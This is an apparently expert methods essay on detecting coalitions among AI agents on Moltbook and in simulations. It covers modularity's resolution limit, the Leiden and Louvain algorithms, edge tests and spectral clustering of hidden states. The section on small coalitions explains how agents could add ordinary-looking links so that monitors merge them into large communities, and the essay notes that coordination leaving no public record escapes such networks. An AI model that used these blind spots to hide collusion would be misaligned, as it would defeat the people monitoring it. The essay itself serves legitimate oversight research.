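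Removing the large forums removes most of what connected the small ones, so the network breaks into pieces. Ten separate cliques of equal size score 0.90 no matter why their members posted where they did, so the jump from 0.39 to 0.90 does not mean that agents in small forums are more loyal to their groups. Price and colleagues accurately describe this network as a fragmented periphery, but the fragmentation is partly a result of the deletion.

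The scores of 0.653 and 0.299 are on a different scale from the first two because Price and colleagues set the resolution parameter γ to 2. They chose this value because the standard γ = 1 produced a few very large communities. The parameter multiplies the term that modularity subtracts for chance, so each community contributes L/m − γ(d/2m)². The two triangles of agents in the first section scored 0.357 with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 they score 6/7 − 1 = −0.143.

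Converting a score from γ = 2 to γ = 1 requires f, the share of edge weight that lies inside groups. A partition that scores 0.653 at γ = 2 would score (f + 0.653)/2 at γ = 1. Since f is between 0.653 and 1, the converted score could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.83. For the comment network, the range is 0.30 to 0.65. Even a converted score would not be enough for a fair comparison, because an algorithm run at γ = 1 would probably choose a different partition.

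The 0.653 also depends partly on how the software broke ties between edges of equal weight. An agent that posted only in m/general has the same weight on all its edges, because each edge records the same shared forum. Thousands of agents did this, and they have many millions of such edges. A cutoff by weight should keep all of these edges or none. But the cutoff kept only 3.2 million edges in total, and only 192 agents lost all their edges, so it must have kept some edges and dropped others of equal weight. Repeating the analysis with ties broken at random would show how much this affects the score.

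Price and colleagues also compare the two networks at γ = 2. In the shared-forum network, 35.2% of edges run between communities, compared with 69.6% in the comment network, and they conclude that commenting crosses community boundaries more readily than posting does. Some of that difference comes from how the networks are constructed. An agent that posts once in a forum gains edges to everyone else who posted there, forming a clique, whereas each comment creates a single edge to the post's author.

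The modularity of 0.352 that Ting and colleagues report is not evidence that Moltbook became less divided between February and May. They planned to collect 10,000 posts, but limits on the site's interface left them with 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. The mean degree of 4.164 and density of 0.011 imply a network of about 380 agents. Its edges represent interactions rather than shared forums, so the closest comparison is the comment network, but that network is far larger and was scored at γ = 2. The site may also have changed. Ting and colleagues call the division relatively weak, and even that may overstate it, because a random network with the same mean degree could score 0.48 or more, although hubs would lower that figure.

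Different algorithms can find different communities even when the edges stay the same. Li and colleagues found 109 communities in their Moltbook comment network with greedy modularity maximization and 18 with label propagation, in which nodes repeatedly adopt the most common label among their neighbors.

Groups based on shared participation can be checked against other information, such as what the forums discuss. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) grouped forums by patterns of user participation, then measured how similar the content was within each group. On Reddit, the average similarity was 0.609, compared with 0.344 when the content was shuffled among the forums. On Moltbook, it was 0.426, compared with 0.347. Shared participation on Moltbook reflects shared subject matter, but much less than it does among people on Reddit.

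### Fourteen accounts promoting one cryptocurrency

The most distinctive community in the 100-agent network has 14 members, all of which promote the cryptocurrency Nano (XNO). They post in the same few cryptocurrency forums, and nearly every pair has an edge. One shared forum would be enough to produce that density, so the match across several forums is more informative, but it has at least three plausible explanations. One person may run all 14 accounts, several Nano supporters may each run their own, or supporters may have shared the same instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people write the configuration files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. Agents with copies of the same file could well end up in the same forums without any contact with each other.

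Some of the names, including XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot, share a prefix, which also suggests a common owner, but any supporter might put the ticker symbol in a name. Numbered names are stronger evidence. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, treats sequences such as MoltBot_1, MoltBot_2 and MoltBot_3 as a sign that one operator registered them all. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same families of agents in several analyses, including one of token promotion, and inferred that a few operators run many agents.

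Price and colleagues found a separate topic of 172 posts, most of them comparing Nano's speed and lack of fees with other cryptocurrencies. All three explanations predict such posts, so their topic doesn't help us choose among the explanations. Copied wording would point to a common operator or a shared template, but varied wording would not rule out either, since a language model can easily rephrase the same message.

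Timing can reveal much more. Li studied four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those in the analysis. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Of their comments with usable timestamps, 99.8% fell on February 5. Their comments were more varied than a typical account's, which was evidence against a single operator, but Li concluded from the timing that one person controlled all four. This is reasonable, but independent programs that watch the same feed can also respond close together. The four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to respond to a new post, so fast replies to new posts do not easily explain the 12-second gaps.

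Price and colleagues built their shared-forum network from posts and left out comments, so it could miss this operation entirely. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) instead links agents that act on the same post or comment within a short time window. Each burst of activity still becomes a clique, but the edges record when agents acted as well as where. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that fan communities can produce the same pattern and that the paper's coordination labels are not ground truth.

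The site's shutdown offers another possible test of whether one person ran the 14 Nano accounts. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, and its agents had to authenticate again afterwards. Accounts run by one person would probably have returned within minutes of one another, while accounts with separate owners would have returned at more scattered times. The comparison group should be other cryptocurrency accounts that were equally active before the shutdown.

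Proof that one operator runs all the accounts would not show that they are a coalition. If one script writes a message and posts it from 14 accounts, there is only one decision-maker, so the accounts are not cooperating. But 14 agents would be acting jointly if they read each other's posts, divided up the forums and changed their plans when one of them failed, even if a person had given them the goal. To tell these cases apart, one could look at what the other accounts do when one is suspended. A fixed script would keep posting from them as before, while agents in a coalition might take over the suspended account's work.

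The distinction affects what a moderator should do. Blocking the owner stops a script, but stopping agents that have learned to work together may require separate owners to change their agents' instructions. The harm to a reader misled by 14 apparently independent recommendations is much the same in both cases.

### When thefts and dead agents count as ties

Two other choices can produce misleading groups even when the edges represent direct contact. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which LLM agents look for food, send messages, give or steal energy, reproduce and leave written notes, called artifacts, for others to read. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50 × 50 grid and lasts up to 3,000 steps, but no agent lives longer than 100 steps.

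The study adds up all the interactions between two agents over the whole run. An encounter counts for 0.1, a message for 0.5, a gift of energy for 1, an exchange of artifacts for 5, a parental link for 10 and a theft for −1. It then finds communities using a form of label propagation that lets agents belong to more than one group.

Adding up edge weights over time can put agents that never lived at the same time in the same community. Suppose agent A lives from step 0 to step 100 and has a child B at step 90, and B has a child C at step 180. A and C never meet, but each has an edge to B with a weight of at least 10, equal to 20 messages, so the algorithm can easily put all three in one community. The main experimental condition lasted 1,671 steps on average, more than 16 full lifetimes, so a community could extend over many generations. *TerraLingua* acknowledges this and compares such groups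 to human communities that outlive their members. The comparison is fair for a tradition or a family, but not for a coalition, because a coalition's members must adjust to each other and A cannot adjust to anything C does.

The study's main evidence that communities share knowledge has the same weakness. On average, 40.6% of the agents in a community read a given artifact, compared with 6.0% of agents outside it. But agents outside the community may have died before the artifact existed or lived on the other side of the grid. Exchanging artifacts also helps create the communities. A fairer test would compare only agents that were alive and nearby while the artifact was available.

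The second choice is to convert negative weights to positive ones before looking for communities, on the grounds that conflict is also a form of social connection. Twelve thefts by one agent from another therefore add 12 to their tie, just as 12 gifts would. In one run, being11 repeatedly took energy from being14, which took energy back and threatened countermeasures. Every theft strengthened their tie, and so did every threat, because a message counts for 0.5 whatever it contains.

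That approach makes sense for finding agents that affect one another, but its groups can mix allies with enemies. To look for alliances, an analyst could keep helpful and hostile acts in separate networks, or use a signed version of modularity, which is higher when positive ties fall inside groups and negative ties fall between them. Threats would still need a negative weight. To avoid grouping agents from different generations together, the analyst could divide a run into windows of perhaps 50 steps, find groups in each window, and check whether the same living agents stay together.

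### Working with the original network

For shared forums, the most direct remedy is to skip the projection. *Generalized L-Modularity for Community Detection Beyond Simple Temporal Networks* (2026) describes a version of modularity by Barber for two-mode networks, in which a group can contain both agents and forums:

Q = (1/m) Σ [Bᵢⱼ − kᵢdⱼ/m], summed over each agent i and forum j in the same group

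Here Bᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i posted in forum j and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of forums the agent used, dⱼ is the number of agents that posted in the forum, and m is the number of agent-forum edges. The null model allows edges only between agents and forums, so it doesn't turn forums into cliques. In the data of Price and colleagues, m is 12,039. For an agent with one forum, the expected number of edges to a forum with 8,000 posters is 8,000/12,039 = 0.66, so posting there adds little to the score. For a forum with 5 posters, the expected number is 0.0004. The method still reveals little about the 88.3% of agents that used a single forum, because the data contain only one edge for each of them.

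If the analysis requires a network of agents, the hypergeometric test, one of four methods in *backbone*, can be applied to each projected edge. Suppose two agents each posted in 5 of the 759 forums and had 3 in common. If both chose forums at random, the probability of sharing at least 3 would be about 1 in 730,000. But the 1,191 agents with two or more forums form 708,645 pairs, so if all of them had posted in 5 forums, about one pair would share at least 3 by chance.

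The hypergeometric test also treats all forums as equally popular. If two agents each posted once, both in m/general, the test gives this match a probability of 1 in 759, which makes it significant. But if 8,000 of the 10,191 agents posted in m/general, two agents chosen at random would both have posted there 62% of the time. Methods that also account for how many agents posted in each forum avoid this mistake. *backbone* (2022) demonstrates one on an artificial network of 30 agents and 75 artifacts with three known communities. The projection was so dense that the communities were invisible, but they were clear after the test removed the edges that chance could explain.

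An edge that passes such a test shows that two agents share more forums than their activity and the forums' popularity would predict. A common interest alone can cause this, so the edges that pass are pairs to investigate.

Analysts should also report results for several ways of building the network, as Price and colleagues did in part. Comparing the groups themselves is more useful than comparing their modularity scores. For the Nano accounts, analysts could check whether the same 14 stay together under all three weightings, in the two-mode network, after the edge tests and in the comment network. If they separate as soon as the weights change, the group probably depends on the method. If they stay together in the shared-forum networks but rarely comment on each other's posts, they have a common subject and perhaps a common owner, but there is still no sign that they respond to one another.

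## A ring of cliques: small groups that modularity merges

Chance or the way an analyst builds a network can make modularity produce groups that mean little. Modularity can also merge groups that are obviously separate. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) shows this with a ring of 30 cliques. Each clique has five nodes, all linked to one another, and one edge joins it to each neighbouring clique. Any sensible method should return 30 groups of five, but merging neighbouring cliques in pairs, into 15 groups of ten, gives a higher modularity.

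### Why the wrong answer wins

Each clique has 10 internal edges, and another 30 edges join the cliques into a ring, so m = 330. The degrees in a clique add up to 5 × 4 + 2 = 22. The two partitions score

Separate cliques: Q = 300/330 − 30 × (22/660)² = 0.876

Neighboring pairs: Q = 315/330 − 15 × (44/660)² = 0.888

The reason becomes clear from what happens to Q when any two groups, s and t, merge. Let Kₛ and Kₜ be their degree sums and eₛₜ the number of edges between them. The merger brings those edges inside a group, which adds eₛₜ/m to Q. It also replaces (Kₛ/2m)² + (Kₜ/2m)² with ((Kₛ + Kₜ)/2m)², which subtracts a further 2KₛKₜ/4m². The net gain is

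ΔQ = eₛₜ/m − KₛKₜ/(2m²)

This is positive whenever eₛₜ is greater than KₛKₜ/2m, the number of edges expected between the groups by chance. For two neighboring cliques, the expected number is 22 × 22/660 ≈ 0.73. They have one edge between them, so merging them raises the score.

In a ring of only 20 of the same cliques, the expected number would be 1.1, and separate cliques would score higher than merged pairs, 0.859 to 0.855. The cliques are identical in both rings, so whether modularity merges two neighbors depends on how many other cliques there are. *From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (2025) points out a related inconsistency. If an analyst takes a merged pair out of the ring and treats it as its own network, modularity favors splitting it.

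This happens because the null model lets every edge end connect to any other in the network. As the network grows, the expected number of edges between two small groups falls toward zero, and eventually a single edge between them looks like a strong tie. The null model's assumption fits a forum poorly, because an agent sees only a few of the posts, however many exist.

Modularity has a resolution limit, a size below which it merges distinct groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy considered two equal groups in a network with m edges, where one edge joins the groups and each has one more edge to the rest of the network. They calculated that the groups merge if each has fewer than √(m/2) internal edges. Groups with more outside links can merge at much larger sizes, up to m/4 internal edges.

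They also looked for hidden groups in five real networks. After finding the partition with the highest modularity they could, they ran the same search inside each community, ignoring its links to the rest. A network of gene regulation in yeast went from 9 communities to 57, and the nervous system of a worm from 4 to 15. The smaller groups all had more internal edges than their nodes' degrees would predict, but this is a weak test, because a search can find such groups in random networks too. Some of the 57 may be due to chance. The experiment shows that the first partition missed some structure, but it doesn't establish how many groups there are.

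### The limit on Moltbook

The comment network that Price and colleagues built from Moltbook has 14,067 agents and 108,512 edges once direction is ignored. They did not calculate its resolution limit, but it follows from the merging rule. If edge weights are also ignored, two groups joined by one edge merge when the product of their degree sums is below 2 × 108,512 = 217,024.

Suppose every agent in two groups of 20 has an edge to every other member of its group, and each group has one edge to the other group and one to the rest of the network. Each group's degree sum is then 20 × 19 + 2 = 382. The product of the two sums is 145,924, which is small enough for the groups to merge. Groups of 22 also merge, but groups of 23 stay separate. Few real groups are this tightly linked, and looser groups must be larger to stay separate. If each agent has edges to only five others in its group, two groups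 of 92 still merge.

Price and colleagues weighted each edge by its number of comments, which changes these figures somewhat. Groups whose members comment on each other repeatedly would be easier to separate.

The limit rises slowly as a forum grows. With a hundred times as many edges, modularity would merge pairs of fully linked groups of up to 68 agents each.

### Turning up the resolution

The usual remedy is the resolution parameter γ, which multiplies the expected number of edges. Two groups then merge only if the number of edges between them exceeds γKₛKₜ/2m. In the ring of 30 cliques, a γ slightly above 660/484 ≈ 1.36 keeps neighboring cliques apart.

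Price and colleagues raised γ to 2 to split a few very large communities into groups that better reflected the variety of forums. In the comment network, they got 56 communities with a median size of 128 agents and a maximum of 1,791. This choice is reasonable for describing the forum, but it does little to separate small groups. Doubling γ lowers the limit for fully linked groups only from 22 agents to 18, because the degree sum of such a group grows roughly with the square of its size, so the product of two degree sums grows with the fourth power. Separating two fully linked groups of five would require a γ above 448.

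One might simply set γ very high. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, showed why this fails: raising γ splits large communities, often before it has separated the small ones. Consider a large community whose edges fall at random, so that it has no groups inside it. Let M be its number of internal edges and α the share of them that cross the best cut into two halves. Each half has a degree sum of about M, so modularity keeps the community whole only if αM is greater than γM²/2m, or

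γ < 2αm/M

Communities with more edges break up at lower values of γ. The table applies both rules to a network with as many edges as Moltbook's comment network. The last column assumes that each member of the large community has an average of 15 links to other members and almost none to outsiders. With more outside links, the community would break up at a smaller size.

| γ | Fully linked groups merge in pairs up to | A large community stays whole up to about |
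|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 agents | 8,800 agents |
| 2 | 18 agents | 4,400 agents |
| 5 | 14 agents | 1,800 agents |
| 10 | 12 agents | 900 agents |
| 50 | 8 agents | 180 agents |

At γ = 50, modularity still merges two groups of eight, while it cuts up any ordinary community of more than about 180.

Sometimes no value of γ recovers every group. Lancichinetti and Fortunato give the example of two cliques of 13 nodes each and one random group whose nodes have 100 links each on average, with a single edge between each pair of groups. If the random group has more than about 230 nodes, every γ merges the cliques, splits the random group, or does both. With 300 nodes, for instance, γ must be above 1.2 to separate the cliques but below about 0.9 to keep the random group whole. At the standard value of 1, modularity both merges the cliques and splits the random group.

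In tests on artificial networks of 10,000 nodes with known communities of 10 to 1,000 nodes, modularity misplaced at least 10% of nodes at every value of the resolution parameter γ, by merging or splitting communities. This happened even when only a tenth of each node's links went outside its community. Another algorithm, Infomap, found the correct partition every time in that setting. A better search would not have helped modularity, because the wrong partitions scored higher than the correct one. When the communities were closer in size, modularity with a well-chosen γ did at least as well as Infomap.

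Xiang and Hu (2011) found in *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* that this conflict depends on how much the communities differ in size and how many links the small ones share, not on the size of the whole network, so a smaller network may not avoid it. A forum with one huge general board and many tiny ones is close to the worst case because its communities differ so much in size.

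### Scanning many resolutions

*Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* (Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, 2007) notes that no principle determines the right γ in advance. Researchers often respond with a resolution scan, in which they repeat the search at many values of γ and look for partitions that stay best over a wide range.

*Post-processing partitions to identify domains of modularity optimization* (2017) describes a method for this called CHAMP. For any fixed partition, Q falls in a straight line as γ rises, so an analyst can draw one line per partition and see which is highest at each point. In the ring, the lines are

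Separate cliques: 0.909 − 0.033γ

Neighboring pairs: 0.955 − 0.067γ

They cross at γ = 1.36. Above that value, the partition into separate cliques has the highest modularity over a wide range of γ, which is a good reason to prefer it. *Gene communities in co-expression networks across different tissues* (2023) used CHAMP on 15 values of γ between 1 and 4 and chose from the two widest ranges.

Price and colleagues did not run a scan but recommended one for future work. A scan of Moltbook would show how much the 56 communities depend on the choice of γ = 2. Each run would still apply one γ to the whole network, though, and a small coalition might appear only at values where the large communities have already broken up. To find small groups, it would therefore help to follow individual groups through the scan. A group of 12 agents that stayed together from γ = 10 to γ = 60 would be worth investigating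 even if the communities around it kept changing.

### A fixed density threshold

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed a different score, the constant Potts model (CPM). It adds up, over all communities,

e − γn(n − 1)/2

where e is the number of edges inside the community and n is its number of nodes. Here γ is a density. Two groups merge only if the share of possible edges between them that actually exist is above γ. Two neighboring cliques in the ring have 25 possible edges between them and one actual edge, a density of 0.04. Any γ between 0.04 and 1 keeps them apart, whether the ring has 30 cliques or 3 million.

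Traag and colleagues call a score resolution-limit-free if any set of communities from the best partition is also the best partition of the subnetwork those communities form. They proved that CPM has this property and modularity doesn't. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) objects that the definition leaves part of the problem unsolved. Tests by Lancichinetti and Fortunato support the objection, since CPM also failed on their networks with communities of 10 to 1,000 nodes. A single density threshold, γ, rarely suits both a tight group of ten and a loose community of a thousand, and Traag and colleagues acknowledge that choosing γ remains difficult.

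CPM also takes no account of how active each agent is, which is a weakness on a forum. Like a uniform null model, it could make the busiest agents look like a dense community when their activity alone explains the links. Anyone using it to look for coalitions should check the groups it finds against rewired copies of the network that keep each agent's degree.

### Louvain and Leiden

To search for high-scoring partitions, Price and colleagues used two popular algorithms, named after the university towns where researchers developed them. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, introduced the Louvain algorithm, which works as follows:

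1. Put every node in its own community.
2. Take each node in turn and move it to the neighboring community that raises the score most, if any move raises it. Keep going through the nodes until no single move helps.
3. Turn each community into one node of a smaller network, adding up the edges between communities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller network until the score stops rising.

Blondel and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm on the same ring of 30 cliques. The first pass found all 30, because a node that moved to the next clique would lose four links and gain one. The second pass treated each clique as a single node, so one move could merge two cliques, and the algorithm returned 15 pairs.

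They suggested that this hierarchy gets around the resolution limit, since an analyst can look at the earlier levels. Those levels can help. According to Fortunato and Hric, Louvain came second in a well-known comparison of algorithms because the testers used its lowest level, which has the smallest groups. But the final partition is still subject to the limit, and the first pass does not always stop at the right groups.

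Louvain has a separate defect, which is that it can produce disconnected communities. If two halves of a community are connected only through one node and that node moves elsewhere, the halves no longer have any link to each other. Even so, moving any one of the remaining nodes may not increase modularity, so they all stay. Step 3 then merges the halves into one node, and the algorithm can no longer separate them.

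Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, designed the Leiden algorithm to fix this. It adds a step between moving nodes and shrinking the network:

1. Move single nodes as Louvain does but, after the first round, revisit only those whose neighbors have moved.
2. Refine each community by starting again from single nodes and merging them only with others in the same community, and only where the connections are strong enough. The algorithm chooses among mergers that raise the score at random, favoring larger gains. A poorly connected community may come out in several parts.
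3. Turn each part into one node of a smaller network, but begin with the parts of the same community grouped together.
4. Repeat on the smaller network, where the parts can now move separately.

Papers often repeat the figures from the abstract of "From Louvain to Leiden", that up to 25% of Louvain's communities are badly connected and up to 16% are disconnected. These are the worst results among six large networks, and they come from running Louvain repeatedly, each time starting from the previous result. In the first run, the share of disconnected communities was usually around 1%, though 23% were badly connected in a network of Amazon products. Leiden guarantees connected communities, but its first run produced badly connected ones even more often than Louvain's did. It did better from the second run on, so analysts should run it more than once.

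Leiden can optimize either modularity or CPM, and only CPM avoids the resolution limit. *A High-Performance Evolutionary Multiobjective Community Detection Algorithm* (2025) correctly notes that Leiden inherits the limit when it optimizes modularity. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) repeats a common error by describing Leiden as developed to address both disconnected communities and the resolution limit. Traag and colleagues say that the two problems are independent. The confusion probably arises because Leiden can be used with CPM.

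Leiden guarantees that, after every run, merging any two of its communities would not raise the score. At γ = 1, merging two neighboring cliques raises modularity, so Leiden cannot return the correct answer for the ring, which is the 30 separate cliques.

### Looking for a small coalition

Modularity can merge a coalition into a large community even if the coalition isn't tiny and takes no care to hide. Suppose ten agents on a forum the size of Moltbook have all exchanged comments with one another, forming 45 edges. All their other comments go to posts in one busy community that accounts for 40,000 of the network's 217,024 edge ends. Once the ten have 21 edges to that community, about two each, merging them into it raises modularity. At γ = 2, it takes 53 edges, still only about five each. Ordinary activity would easily produce that many, and agents that wanted to blend in could add them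 deliberately.

If modularity finds no small groups in a large population, a monitor has learned almost nothing about whether small coalitions exist. Collecting data from more agents makes the problem worse unless the analyst also divides the data.

One way to divide a merged community is to search inside each community separately, as Fortunato and Barthélemy did. In a community with 10,000 internal edges, the limit for fully linked groups falls from 22 agents to 12, and in one with 1,000 edges it falls to 7. Each extra search can also find groups that arose by chance, so every community needs its own comparison with rewired copies. These searches also miss any coalition that the first partition split across communities.

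Building the network from a shorter period also helps. On February 3, the comment network of Price and colleagues had 1,738 agents and roughly 3,900 edges, which puts the limit at 9 agents. But a coalition whose members interact once a week would have too few edges on any given day to stand out.

If the size of the target group is known, it can be built into the search. *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities* (Silva, Aref and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to Leiden for communities outside a chosen size range. On networks of 128 nodes in two equal groups, plain Leiden often reached a higher modularity, but the constrained version came much closer to the true groups when these were reasonably distinct. The same constraint would be awkward for finding a coalition of ten among 14,067 agents, because it would also force all the other agents into groups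 of about ten, most of them meaningless.

Letting agents belong to several groups does not remove the bias toward merging either. Pizzorno (2026), in *Quality, Stability, and Selection*, tested four scores for overlapping communities on networks with known groups. None could reliably compare a division into larger groups with a division into smaller ones, and a version of modularity for overlapping groups always gave some division with fewer groups a higher score than the true one.

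Pizzorno recommends testing a score on a network with known groups before relying on it, and a monitor can do this with its own data. It could pick ten agents at random from the real network, add the links that a coalition of ten might have, run the whole analysis and see whether the method puts those ten in one group. Repeating this with different agents, sizes and numbers of links would show which coalitions the method can find. If it recovers planted groups of 40 but almost never groups of 10, finding no coalitions in the real network is some evidence that there are none of 40, but coalitions of 10 could still be present.

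## Coalitions read from hidden states: what spectral clustering can show

The networks so far came from public records of replies, comments and shared forums, so agents that coordinate without leaving such a record would not stand out in them. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) instead build a network from the agents' hidden states, the lists of internal numbers that a neural network computes from each input before it produces an output. They link two agents more strongly the more their hidden states reveal about each other, then split the network in two. They argue that a coalition may show up in hidden states before it affects behavior, and that the method can tell real coupling from mere similarity.

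The method found real structure in the experiments, but the agents in each group also received the same input, which alone could have produced the groups.

### Edges from mutual information

The edges in this network are weighted by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

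Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 equally often, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. If they always match, their joint entropy is also 1 bit and their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If they are independent, their joint entropy is 2 bits and their mutual information is 0. If they always take opposite values, their mutual information is again 1 bit, since each determines the other.

Mutual information does not show where a dependence comes from. Two strangers who follow the same weather forecast will tend to carry umbrellas on the same days, so knowing whether one has an umbrella helps predict whether the other does, even though neither has influenced the other.

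### Splitting a network with an eigenvector

Suppose four agents have the following mutual information:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A good split leaves little weight between the two sides. Minimizing that weight alone often just cuts off one weakly connected agent, so Berg and colleagues use the normalized cut, which also takes account of the size of each side:

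Ncut = cut/vol(A) + cut/vol(B)

Here cut is the total weight of the edges between sides A and B, and vol is the sum of the weighted degrees on a side. Every agent in the example has a weighted degree of 0.7. Splitting a and b from c and d cuts four edges of 0.1, so Ncut = 0.4/1.4 + 0.4/1.4 = 0.571. Cutting off a alone gives 1.33, and splitting a and c from b and d gives 1.71.

Four agents have only seven possible splits, but 100 agents have about 6 × 10²⁹. Spectral clustering replaces the search with a calculation:

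1. Give each agent i a number fᵢ, and add up wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all pairs, where wᵢⱼ is the weight between i and j. The sum is small when strongly linked agents have similar numbers. The matrix behind this sum is the graph Laplacian, L = D − M, where M is the table above and D has the degrees on its diagonal. The first row of L is 0.7, −0.5, −0.1, −0.1.
2. Divide the sum by Σdᵢfᵢ², where dᵢ is the degree of agent i. If a and b have the number 1 and c and d have −1, this gives 1.6/2.8 = 0.571, which is the normalized cut. For sides of unequal size, two other values do the same job.
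3. Now let the numbers take any values, as long as Σdᵢfᵢ = 0. This condition rules out the useless solution of giving every agent the same number. Mathematicians call this step a relaxation, because it loosens the requirement that there be only two values.
4. Find the numbers that make the ratio smallest. They come from the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2)MD^(−1/2). This is the Fiedler vector.
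5. Put the agents with positive entries on one side and those with negative entries on the other.

In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.571, 1.714 and 1.714, and the Fiedler vector is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The signs of its entries give the best split, whose normalized cut equals the second eigenvalue. In general, that eigenvalue is only a lower bound on the smallest normalized cut, and using the vector's entries to form two groups can give a poor split.

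von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, warns that the result comes with no guarantee of quality. One of the tutorial's examples is a network shaped like a ladder with some rungs missing. The best way to halve it cuts two edges, but a version of the method that uses L without normalizing it cuts the ladder lengthwise. With 200 nodes, that means cutting 50 edges. According to von Luxburg, the method is popular mainly because it reduces to a standard problem in linear algebra that is easy to solve. It can also fail on sparse networks, but a network of mutual information has a weight for every pair.

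### Two groups from any matrix

Since all the degrees dᵢ are positive, Σdᵢfᵢ = 0 means the values fᵢ cannot all have the same sign. Splitting by sign therefore always returns two groups, even if the data have no group structure.

Suppose the mutual information is 0.11 between a and b and between c and d, and 0.10 for every other pair. An estimation error of 0.01 could easily cause that difference. The Fiedler vector is nevertheless exactly the same as before:

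| | Clear groups | Nearly uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Weight within each pair | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Weight between the pairs | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fiedler vector | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Second eigenvalue | 0.57 | 1.29 |
| Third eigenvalue | 1.71 | 1.35 |
| Within/across ratio R | 5 | 1.1 |

The eigengap, or difference between consecutive eigenvalues, after the second eigenvalue is 1.14 for the clear groups but only 0.06 for the nearly uniform matrix. The Davis-Kahan theorem uses this gap to limit how far an error in the matrix can rotate the space spanned by the first two eigenvectors. Roughly, the sine of the rotation angle is at most the size of the error divided by the eigengap. An error of size 0.1 can therefore rotate the space by at most about 5 degrees in the clear case. In the nearly uniform case the error is larger than the eigengap, so the theorem sets no limit,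 and another sample could produce completely different groups.

The eigengap can also suggest how many groups there are. If twelve agents form three groups of four, with the same weights as in the clear case, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.52 and 0.52, followed by nine at 1.22. The jump after the third suggests three groups. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) points out that spectral clustering does not determine this number, so the analyst has to supply it. The eigengap works well when groups are distinct but becomes ambiguous when they overlap. Choosing among larger numbers of groups is harder still, as a later case with 90,704 agents shows.

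Berg and colleagues rely mainly on the ratio R, the average mutual information between agents on the same side divided by the average between agents on opposite sides. They caution against reading much into a split when R is close to 1. But as with modularity, searching for a good split tends to push R slightly above 1 even in noise, so R needs to be compared with its values on shuffled copies of the data. The paper mentions using a threshold for R but does not set one.

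### Twelve agents in three groups

The main experiment used twelve small neural networks that learned by trial and error over 20,000 episodes. They were in three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. In every episode, each agent chose one of four actions. Its reward depended on the share of its group that chose the group's most common action, with a bonus of 0.5 if it matched its partner.

Each agent's input consisted of its own identity, a target shared with its whole group, and a second target shared only with its partner. Each target had four possible values, and different groups received independent targets.

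After training, Berg and colleagues recorded hidden states over 150 episodes. They sampled 8 of the 32 hidden units in each agent and sorted each unit's values into 8 bins of equal width. For each pair of agents, they then averaged the mutual information over the 64 combinations of units.

They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. In four, the first split separated one whole group from the other two, the best result possible when splitting three groups in two. Only 3 of the 2,047 possible splits do this, so noise is not a plausible explanation. In the fifth run, one agent was on the wrong side. When three groups are equally distinct, the second and third eigenvalues are equal and noise determines which group is separated. If a group's entries in the Fiedler vector are close to zero, noise can also split that group.

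Splitting each side again recovered all six pairs in all five runs. The fifth run is puzzling because the first split must have separated the misplaced agent from its partner. The second split may have started from the true groups in that run.

In another version of the game, two agents swapped groups after 10,000 of 25,000 episodes. Average reward dipped and then recovered, while the mutual information came to reflect the new groups in all five runs. Berg and colleagues conclude that hidden states revealed a reorganization that behavior did not. But average reward is only one measure of behavior, and tracking which agents chose the same actions might also have revealed the swap.

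### What shared input can explain

In the design Berg and colleagues describe, agents have no memory, exchange no messages and do not see each other's actions. Once training stops, an agent's hidden state depends only on its current input, which consists of its fixed identity and its two targets. The targets have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so each agent has at most 16 different hidden states. Berg and colleagues do not make this argument, but it relies only on their design.

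Agents in different groups receive independent targets, so the true mutual information between them is zero. Members of a group share one target, and partners share both. If the networks respond to their targets at all, their hidden states will reflect the three groups and six pairs that the researchers built into the inputs. Even untrained networks with random weights should show this pattern.

Training may strengthen or weaken the pattern, but it cannot create dependence between agents whose inputs are independent. Agents can also earn the full reward without using the targets. For example, a group could do so by always choosing action 1, and its members' hidden states could still vary with their shared target.

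The same reasoning applies to the exchange of agents. An agent's hidden states can depend on those of its new group only once it starts receiving that group's target. A measurement taken right after the exchange, before any learning, should therefore already show the new groups.

Berg and colleagues ran a control experiment to rule out similarity alone as an explanation. They trained twelve agents separately, each to copy a fixed function assigned to its group. Given the same input, members of a group chose the same action 98.4% of the time. The researchers then gave each agent its own random input and measured the hidden states. R was 1.01, and the split did not isolate any group.

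This control was almost certain to show no groups, because agents that do not communicate and receive independent inputs have independent hidden states, whatever they have learned. The agents from the main game would also have shown no groups if each had received its own independent targets.

The researchers also measured the control agents with a shared input. Groups then appeared, which they describe as spurious.

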